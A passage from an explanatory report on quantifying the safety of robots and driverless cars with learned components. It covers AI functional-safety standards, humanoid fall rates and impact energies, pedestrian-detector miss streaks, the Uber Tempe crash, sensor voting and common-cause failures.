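They would now put more weight on how confident engineers are in a claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) also starts from the point that claims about safety are rarely certain. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, but can't say how often it fails if that belief is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the overall failure probability could be as high as about 1%. On this reasoning, engineers claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would need to have less than a one-in-a-billion doubt about the claim, and few are that confident.

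The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly what they claim about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: use the system with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or accept a looser requirement at first. They regard the last as a political decision about acceptable risk. Some requirements have instead become tighter. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a protection system that failed on no more than one demand in ten million, and by 2011 the requirement for a proposed new reactor was a hundred times stricter.

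### Standards for learned components

Learned models make certification harder because nobody writes down in advance exactly what they should do. A programmer can check a light curtain's software against the rule "stop if a beam breaks," but no comparable rule defines what a person looks like in a camera image.

The main document on this problem is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases. Further training on everyday data can make this worse by steering the model toward common situations and away from rare, critical ones. A model that keeps learning in use also drifts from the behavior engineers tested. The report classifies AI technology by how well it could comply with existing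 safety standards and how much it affects the system's safety. It proposes safeguards, including a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits.

TR 5469 is non-binding guidance, according to the testing company Nemko. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards institute, Part 1 covers learned components inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against a system using AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For cars, ISO published an AI safety specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. A planned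 follow-up, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, will set general requirements and became a preliminary project in March 2026.

For now, the easiest design to justify puts a conventional safety function around a learned controller. The neural network can choose every movement of the arm, while a light curtain with a hardware stop protects anyone who enters the robot cell. The network's mistakes then determine how often the stop is needed, but engineers can still calculate the stop's failure rate from a fault tree. This works only for hazards that a simple sensor can recognize. A light curtain can detect a person, but AGIBOT's cleaning robot couldn't have used one to recognize that the food on the table still belonged to a customer.

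## How often walking robots fall and what a fall does

A protective stop that cuts the power can make a walking robot fall on someone. Even with the power on, the robot could fall at any step, and it takes thousands of steps an hour.

### From steps to hours

If a robot takes s steps a second and has a probability p of falling on each one:

**falls per hour = 3,600 × s × p**

At two steps a second, a robot takes 7,200 steps an hour. The table also assumes that each step covers half a meter.

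| Chance of a fall per step | Walking time per fall | Distance per fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 minutes | 500 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 hours | 50 km |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 139 hours | 500 km |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,389 hours | 5,000 km |

A robot that falls once in a million steps and walks four hours a day will fall about every five weeks. A fleet of 10,000 would have 288 falls a day.

These rates are for level ground. Suppose 1% of the robot's steps are on stairs, where it falls once in 10,000 steps. Stairs then double its overall fall rate, to one fall every 70 hours. A laboratory would struggle to detect this added risk, because the robot would climb a 15-step flight without falling 99.85% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming that success rate would take about 2,000 flights without a fall.

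Small changes in the height or depth of stairs can greatly change how often a robot falls. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) tested a humanoid controller 100 times on each of many straight staircases. With treads 30 cm deep, it succeeded every time on steps 4 cm high, 95% of the time at 8 cm and 12% at 13 cm. In 70 of the 88 falls at 13 cm, the foot had hit the front of a step. On steps 11.5 cm high, increasing the tread depth from 30 cm to 35 cm raised the success rate from 52% to 96%.

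Pushes add falls in proportion to how often they happen. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a humanoid ten times each while it walked and ran. It fell once when walking and three times when running. If someone bumps the hypothetical robot that hard once every ten hours, and 10% of the bumps make it fall, it will fall about every 58 hours instead of every 139. One fall in ten trials is weak evidence for that 10%.

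### Why published results are hard to compare

The robot in *ReLoco* got up and carried on after all four falls, so it resumed its task in 20 trials out of 20. A success rate based on task completion would be 100%, even though the robot could have hit a person standing nearby four times. *RPL* (2026) uses a much stricter criterion, under which a single misstep ends the trial. A Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on a 50 m course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) requires the robot to reach the endpoint and stop stably for a trial to count as a success.

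Researchers also leave out some of the most dangerous trials. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes push tests on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. The researchers planned five trials at each strength of push but stopped at the first fall to avoid damaging the robot. A controller that stays upright after 80% of pushes has a one-in-three chance of staying upright through all five. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) reports five successes in five trials for Digit on a board covered in poppy seeds or olive oil, which leaves an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. The researchers considered some outdoor tests of competing controllers unsafe and skipped them.

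Longer walks are easier to convert into fall rates, but most are still short. The robot in *Hiking in the Wild* completed a four-minute "long-duration" test without a fall, but by the rule of three, it could still fall as often as every 80 seconds. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. By the same rule, it could still fall as often as every 13 minutes, or every 430 m.

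In September 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported the publication of the first international standard for testing how legged robots move. The standard includes trials on stairs, slopes and obstacles, and would let buyers compare robots under the same conditions.

### Long outdoor trials

In field tests, older robots sometimes went long stretches without a fall and sometimes fell often. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports no falls in a week of full-day outdoor tests with Digit, without a safety gantry to catch it. If Digit spent 30 hours of that week walking, the true rate could still be one fall every ten hours. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) reports that Digit, using a later controller, walked more than four miles of hiking trails in Berkeley.

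Four-legged robots did worse in an old mine. In *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019), every long mission ended in a fall. One robot walked 240 m before it slipped on gravel and fell. At about 10 cm a step, that is roughly 2,400 steps, which would take 20 minutes at two steps a second.

A fall count also leaves out falls that a person prevented by stepping in early. *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024) describes forest surveys in which a safety operator followed a four-legged robot with a remote control. The paper reports the mean distance and time between interventions, counting only the stretches when the robot was walking by itself. Including the time when it stood still or a person steered it would have made it look more reliable.

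The best public figure from a fleet comes from Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and other sites. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives Spot's earlier controller a "mean time between falls of hundreds of hours." It says a newer, partly learned controller falls less often, but gives no rate. Customers' robots had walked more than 250,000 km in total.

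Boston Dynamics also runs a test fleet for more than 2,000 hours a week. If each robot fell once every 300 hours, the company would see about seven falls a week, enough to notice a large improvement within a month or two. To support a claim of one fall per 1,000 hours, the fleet would have to run for 3,000 hours without a fall, which would take about ten days.

No maker of humanoids appears to have published a comparable fall rate for its commercial fleet. Spot's record is a poor substitute, because a four-legged robot with a low body is much easier to balance. According to OODA Loop's *Humanoid Robots Are Learning to Fall Well*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, has said that some falls at work are expected at this stage.

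### The Beijing half marathons

The largest public tests of humanoid endurance are two 21 km races in Beijing. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives the 2025 results, and Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (2026) covers the 2026 finishers.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 | 102 |
| Finishers | 6 | 47 |
| Share that finished | 29% | 46% |
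| Winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |

Human help changed as well. In 2025, operators guided the robots throughout the race, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), and handlers rushed in to steady robots that stumbled. In 2026, nearly 40% of the robots navigated by themselves, and their teams could intervene in only four kinds of situation. Staff followed in vehicles to deal with low or overheated batteries. The other teams could still steer by remote control, but the organizers multiplied their times by 1.2. Of the 47 finishers, 18 were autonomous and 29 remote-controlled. Autonomous robots therefore made up 38% of finishers, close to their share of all the robots, so the two groups finished at about the same rate.

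Neither race has a published count of falls. Many robots fell regularly in 2025. 李, 陶 and 陈 (2026), reporting from the course, saw far fewer falls in 2026. WYSU (2026), an American radio station, mentions one robot that fell flat at the start and another that bumped into a barrier. The number of finishers can't replace a count of falls, because a robot can drop out without falling, for example with an overheated motor, and a robot that falls can get up and finish.

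A single robot's run gives a rough bound on its fall rate. Tiangong Ultra, which won in 2025, finished the 2026 race in an hour and 15 minutes with no human intervention. If it also never fell, its true rate could still be as high as one fall every 25 minutes, or every 7 km. The organizers started the robots one at a time, 30 seconds apart, which made the course easier than a busy street (胡 and 王, 2026, *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!*).

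### The energy of a fall

How badly a fall can hurt someone depends first on the robot's mass and height. Digit weighs about 45 kg and is about 1.6 m tall. If its center of mass is halfway up, a fall to the floor releases:

**E = m × g × H / 2 = 45 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 353 joules**

Here m is the robot's mass, H is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot topples like a rigid pole, its top hits the floor at √(3gH), or 6.9 meters per second.

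A falling robot hits a person in its path before it reaches the ground. At an angle θ from vertical, it has released E × (1 − cos θ), where E is the energy released in a full fall.

| What the top of the robot hits | Angle | Energy released | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest of an adult 0.8 m away | 30° | 47 J | 2.5 m/s |
| Head of a toddler 0.8 m tall, 1.4 m away | 60° | 177 J | 4.9 m/s |
| Someone lying on the floor | 90° | 353 J | 6.9 m/s |

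For comparison, US aviation rules limit how severely a small drone flown over people may injure someone. One category of drone may cause an injury no more severe than that from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) of energy. For another category, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 J). The fall onto the adult releases about three times the lower limit, and the fall onto the toddler about twelve times.

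The comparison is rough. A person absorbs only part of the energy, and a robot's broad, padded chest spreads the blow more than a drone's frame does. But a heavy robot can also pin someone to the floor, which a drone can't. Predicting an injury would require crash tests that measure the force on each part of the body.

Walking slowly does little to reduce this energy. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 meters a second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, a 45 kg robot has less than 6 J of energy from its forward motion, but it releases 353 J if it topples. But running at the 2026 half-marathon winner's average pace, about 7 meters a second, would add another 1,100 J.

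### Who is within reach

The injury rate from falls is the fall rate multiplied by the probabilities that someone is within reach, that the robot then hits them, and that the blow injures them.

Suppose the robot that falls every 139 hours has someone within reach 5% of the time, hits that person in a quarter of the falls that happen then, and injures them in half of those hits. It would then injure someone about once every 22,000 hours of walking. A fleet of 10,000 such robots, each walking four hours a day, would cause nearly two injuries a day.

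This calculation assumes that falls are no more likely when people are nearby. That isn't true of falls caused by bumps, because whoever bumps into the robot is always within reach. In the earlier example, the robot takes a hard bump every ten hours and falls 10% of the time. Even if it lands on the person in only one of 20 such falls, and half of those hits cause an injury, bumps injure someone every 4,000 hours, more than five times as often as all other falls do.

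Keeping people away therefore reduces harm because fewer people bump the robot and fewer are nearby when it falls. An older edition of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* tells people to stay at least 2 m from the robot on level ground and never to stand below it on stairs. People can keep such distances from a robot in a fenced part of a warehouse, but not from one that helps them out of bed.

### When stopping causes the fall

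A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet. Without those corrections, a small lean in a rigid 1.6 m robot grows by a factor of about 2.7 every third of a second. A humanoid whose knees lose power may collapse. If a protective stop cut the power once every ten hours and dropped the robot each time, stops would cause 14 times as many falls as walking does.

Freezing in mid-step can also cause a fall. In *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019), 10 of 33 timed runs ended in falls. In one, the robot hit a vehicle's bumper, paused (a safety feature meant to prevent falls), and then aborted its walk. It fell because a software bug meant it was still using the wrong number of contact points when it planned how to balance.

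新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) reports that the organizers of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 put crash pads at the end of the 100 m track because sprinting robots couldn't stop right after the finish, even on command.

Alternatively, the robot can use its motors to kneel, sit or lie down in a controlled descent. If it lowers its center of mass by half before it tips over, the remaining fall releases half the energy. But the motors, sensors and balance software must keep working for another second or two. A fault that makes the stop necessary may also prevent the descent, so engineers have to include that shared cause in the fault tree.

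Software can still soften a fall that is already under way. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a small neural network that detects when the robot can't recover its balance, then switches control to a second network trained to protect the robot. On a Unitree G1, this reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with an unprotected fall. The method protects the robot's parts, but a movement that spares its head could swing an arm into a bystander.

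A false alarm can make a stable robot drop to the floor. *SafeFall* reports a false alarm rate of 0.06%. That would be very low if it were a rate per walk, but if it were a rate per check, at 50 checks a second, it would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) reports no false alarms from its fall predictor and enough warning time for a robot to react.

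A smaller, lighter body reduces harm even when all the software fails. Halving a robot's mass at the same height halves the energy of a fall. A robot half as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has an eighth of the mass and falls with a sixteenth of the energy. An 80 cm version of Digit would release about 22 J instead of 353 J, but it couldn't reach a kitchen counter.

### The standard for robots that balance

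ISO has been writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to the ISO proposal, existing standards left a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

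The project had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, when experts could still comment on the text. In September it was still unpublished and had no announced publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyer's guide. A European version is also in preparation, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, so manufacturers will probably have no finished standard specific to walking robots when they have to show that their machines are safe.

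According to ISO's public summary, the draft deals with all significant hazards, in normal use and in misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The summary doesn't give a maximum fall rate or specify how a robot should stop. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a workplace.

Part 1 applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The standard would cover a humanoid carrying crates in a closed warehouse, but not the same robot carrying laundry in a home with a toddler.

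## From missed video frames to missed pedestrians

A driverless car can stop only for the people it detects. Its detector is usually a neural network that takes a camera image, or a scan from a lidar (a laser device that measures distances), and draws a box around each person and vehicle. Researchers score detectors on recorded drives in which human annotators have drawn the correct boxes. The score measures how well the detector's boxes match the annotators' boxes, but it isn't a collision rate.

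### Frames and encounters

A frame is a single image or scan, and the examples here assume ten frames a second. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, counted over all frames, and the miss rate is one minus recall. A false alarm is a box that the detector draws where there is no real object. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates for different groups of pedestrians. It uses a common rule that a pedestrian counts as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

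An encounter between the car and a person it could hit lasts many frames, and the car can often stop in time even if it misses the person in some of them. A tracker links the detection boxes from frame to frame, estimates each object's speed and keeps following an object when detection briefly fails. A planner then predicts where the objects will go and chooses the car's path and speed, and the controls brake or steer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

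The number of misses a car can afford depends on its speed and distance. If it travels at speed v and a pedestrian stands still at distance R, it must brake at:

**a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))**

Here t is the car's reaction time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors with formulas of this kind, using a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking limit of 10 m/s². Suppose someone steps out 27 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the detector finds the person at once, the car must brake at 4.2 m/s². After nine missed frames it must brake at 9.3 m/s², and after ten at 10.8 m/s², which exceeds the limit, so the detector must find the person by the tenth frame.

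### Two detectors with the same score

If a detector has 99% recall on each frame and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. In a fleet with a million ten-frame encounters a day, this would happen about once every 270 billion years.

A second detector never detects one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual coat. Its risk per encounter is at least 10⁻⁴, so the same fleet would fail to detect about 100 people a day. These people add only 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, so this detector can also have a recall of exactly 99%. If all its misses were of this kind, it would never detect one pedestrian in 100, with the same recall.

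Most real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The table assumes that recall stays at 99% but one miss makes another more likely.

| Average length of a gap | Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 frames (independent) | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 2 frames | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 frames | 80% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 frames | 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

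Doubling the average gap from one frame to two makes a complete miss about 2,000 trillion times as likely but doesn't change the benchmark score.

Testing for persistent misses requires many different pedestrians. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a complete miss to support a complete-miss rate of at most 10⁻⁴. Filming 300 people for 1,000 frames each gives 300,000 frames, but even if the detector completely misses none of them, the upper bound on the share of people it always misses is still 1%.

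The cause of an error often determines whether it persists. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a detector that misjudges an oncoming car's position, so the software gets the car's speed wrong. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from frame to frame, but a car whose surface reflects light badly will cause the same error every time. The paper proposes multiplying three numbers: how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the detector makes a harmful series of errors in it, and how often that series ends in a crash. These correspond to exposure, p and h.

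### How long real misses last

In recorded traffic, Kaul and colleagues found that BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, produced no matching box for a vehicle directly ahead for 160 consecutive frames, or about 16 seconds. Its recall for cars on that dataset was only 56%, but if misses were independent, a run that long would still have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. The detector may have placed a box near the vehicle in some of those frames, because a box whose center is 2.1 m off counts as a miss.

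In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to hide the vehicle ahead from a driving program for varying lengths of time as both cars approached a red light. Receiving the vehicle's position in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest gap mattered much more, and when gaps were short, the car could avoid a crash even with infrequent detections.

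Gaps much shorter than ten frames can also cause crashes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead sometimes vanished from the lidar data for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

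A crash estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers count every missed frame or count each unbroken run of missed frames as one gap. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran a lidar detector with about 90% recall on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. They found three gaps that could have caused a serious crash, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives 12.1 misses an hour. They estimated that highway drivers spend about 20% of their time in situations where such a miss would matter, which gave an estimate of one serious crash every 25 minutes. Counting the three gaps instead would give one about every 2.3 hours.

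Both figures are far too pessimistic for a real car, as Oboril and colleagues acknowledge. They used a single academic detector and assumed that the vehicle ahead always stood still. They also point out that counting frames gives one gap of 500 frames the same score as 100 gaps of five frames, although the long gap is much more dangerous.

### Which misses matter

Benchmark results can also leave out pedestrians who matter for safety. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark built from German street scenes. Researchers usually report results on its "reasonable" subset, which includes only people who are tall enough in the image and at least 65% visible. These rules can exclude someone standing right in front of the car. One leading detector had an average miss rate of 8.7% on this subset and 32.6%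 on people who were less visible.

Feifel and colleagues propose a separate score for clearly visible people within the car's braking distance, which they put at 22 m for a car doing 30 km/h on a slippery road. This is a sensible starting point, but a person partly hidden behind a parked van can be in just as much danger.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further and gives a scene a score of zero if the detector misses someone the vehicle could fatally hit. In one street scene, the detector finds five of nine objects and has no false alarms, so its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 100%. But one of the missed objects is a cyclist, so the safety score is zero.

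Kaul and colleagues instead weight each error by the braking involved. For a missed object, they use the hardest braking the car would have needed during the gap in detection. For a false alarm, they use the total speed the car would have lost by braking for it. The table shows their results for cars in one dataset, counting each vehicle or false alarm once, however many frames it lasts.

| System | Missed cars | Missed cars needing hard braking | False alarms | Speed lost to false alarms, total |
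|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint has more false alarms than AB3DMOT but would lose a third less speed to them, because its false alarms don't last as long. BEVFusion has by far the fewest false alarms but misses the most cars. Some of these differences arise because Kaul and colleagues gave all three systems the same confidence threshold, although the systems calculate confidence differently.

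Across the study's two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors were too mild to count as critical. Even the critical misses were mostly harmless. The method ignores lanes and includes vehicles on the other side of the road, and about 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the driverless car's path. If that share holds for BEVFusion, only about 90 of its 3,865 missed cars were both in the way and close enough to need hard braking. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures worth studying, but say the scores can't replace tests of the whole car.

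### The cost of false alarms

If a car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. On a highway, the error has to last fairly long for this to happen. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a serious crash only if the car behind is less than 20 m away. Shorter or gentler braking mostly annoys the passengers, but if it happens often enough, an operator may make the system less sensitive.

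The benchmark that Feifel and colleagues examined averages the miss rate over settings that allow between 0.01 and one false alarm per image. At ten images a second, that ranges from one false alarm every ten seconds to ten every second, so a car that braked for every false alarm could hardly drive.

Waiting for confirmation helps if false alarms are brief. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and gives a false alarm in 1% of them, independently. A car that brakes at the first alarm would brake needlessly about 360 times an hour. If it waits for three in a row, it would do so about once in 28 hours. Waiting delays braking by 0.2 seconds, in which a car doing 50 km/h travels almost 3 m. But it does little to prevent needless braking when false alarms persist, as in a 19-second case that Kaul and colleagues found.

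### The Tempe crash

Uber chose a much longer wait for its test cars. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

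| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
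| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This would count as a success on a benchmark that scores only whether the detector found an object, but only as misses on one that also requires the right label.

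The changing labels did harm because the planning software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Without those positions, the software couldn't detect that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or, when her label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", predicted that she would follow the lane. Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this failure in simulation. Their program received the pedestrian's position in every frame, but the tracker kept treating her as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the program could no longer estimate her speed and didn't brake.

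When the car first detected Herzberg, about 107 m ahead, it could have stopped by braking at about 2 m/s². At 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 4.5 m/s². By the time the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 11 m/s², assuming the same 0.3-second reaction time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the car could brake at no more than about 9 m/s² on that road.

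Uber had also programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator. After the second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber's design then called for an alert and a gradual slowdown, with no hard braking to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

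The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the car's sensors worked perfectly.

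The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. In theory, a crash required Uber's software, Volvo's braking and the operator all to fail, but switching on Uber's software disabled Volvo's braking, and the operator often wasn't watching the road.

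Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### Adding more sensors

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses, but the car needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and fails independently of the others.

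| When the car brakes | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a hazard | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two sensors can reduce either misses or false alarms, at the expense of the other. A majority vote of three reduces both.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, bases its safety argument on such a vote. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour caused by sensing mistakes and other failures of the car. Testing for this directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year of driving by 3.3 million typical American drivers. They propose a vote among three separately engineered systems based on different technologies, such as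 cameras, radar and lidar.

Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p in an hour. If two systems were independent, they would both miss it with probability p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying this by a constant, c. The vote fails if any of the three pairs fails, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². Dangerous false alarms have the same bound, which gives a total of:

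**6 × c × p²**

If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each system then needs only about 100,000 hours of testing.

They argue that the sensors' errors are nearly independent because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can misread metal objects, which rarely cause problems for a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects, while lidar may report objects that aren't there because of reflections in the air. They add that these false detections would make the car slow down, which would make sudden braking less dangerous.

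This is a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, but the target allows very few. With p at 10⁻⁵, c can be no higher than about 1.7, meaning any two systems can fail together at most 1.7 times as often as they would by chance. By the rule of three, confirming this for one pair would take about 18 billion hours without a joint failure, which is longer than testing the whole car would take. Engineers can learn faster by staging fog, low sun and dirty lenses, but they can only stage shared causes they have thought of.

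### The beta factor

Safety engineers often describe this dependence with a single number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If two sensors each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

**β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²**

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that coincide. If two sensors fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁴ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸.

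| Share of failures with a common cause, β | Chance that both sensors fail in an hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

When β is 5%, the two sensors fail together 500 times as often as they would by coincidence, and adding the second sensor makes complete failures only 20 times rarer instead of 10,000 times. With p at 10⁻⁵, the same β would give Mobileye's vote a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, 500 times the target.

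The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. It therefore implies that a third sensor would hardly help, even if that sensor were radar and the shared cause were fog. A literature review from Punnekkat's group at Mälardalen University in Sweden says the beta factor model has become standard because IEC 61508 considers it, but engineers have to work out how to apply it in their own industry. For perception, they would have to estimate β from joint failures, which are rare in any test of reasonable length.

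A software monitor can have the same weakness as a second sensor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts collisions using a driving network's own perception. On one such network, UniAD, the monitor caught only 12.5% of the collisions with objects the network had missed, at a 10% false alarm rate. *TRIM* (2026) also uses a detector's internal signals, but tracks them over several frames to predict misses. Several frames may reveal more than one, but the monitor still depends on the detector it is checking.

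### Programs that failed together

Two detectors that share no parts, training data or designers can still tend to miss the same pedestrians, because some people are hard to detect. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each detector independently misses one in ten of them and nobody else. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent across all pedestrians, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. Instead, both miss one in 100 of the hard-to-detect pedestrians, or one in 10,000 of all pedestrians, which is 100 times as many.

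*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found the same kind of dependence in ordinary software. Programmers who had never spoken to each other wrote 27 versions of the same program. Most versions were very reliable, but the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

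The result threatened the popular method of taking a majority vote among several versions of a program. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli agreed with them on the main point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that where testing can't establish independence, the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

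Extra versions can still help despite the experiment's result, because two versions that fail together ten times as often as chance predicts can be far more reliable as a pair than either is alone. The University of Washington's *Probably not*, a lecture summary, is more cautious and says the benefit may be additive, but not multiplicative.

The other objection used to be that three versions took about three times as much work as one. Language models have greatly reduced that work, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with large numbers of versions. But if the same model writes every version, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 separate programmers.

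## What Waymo's crash record measures

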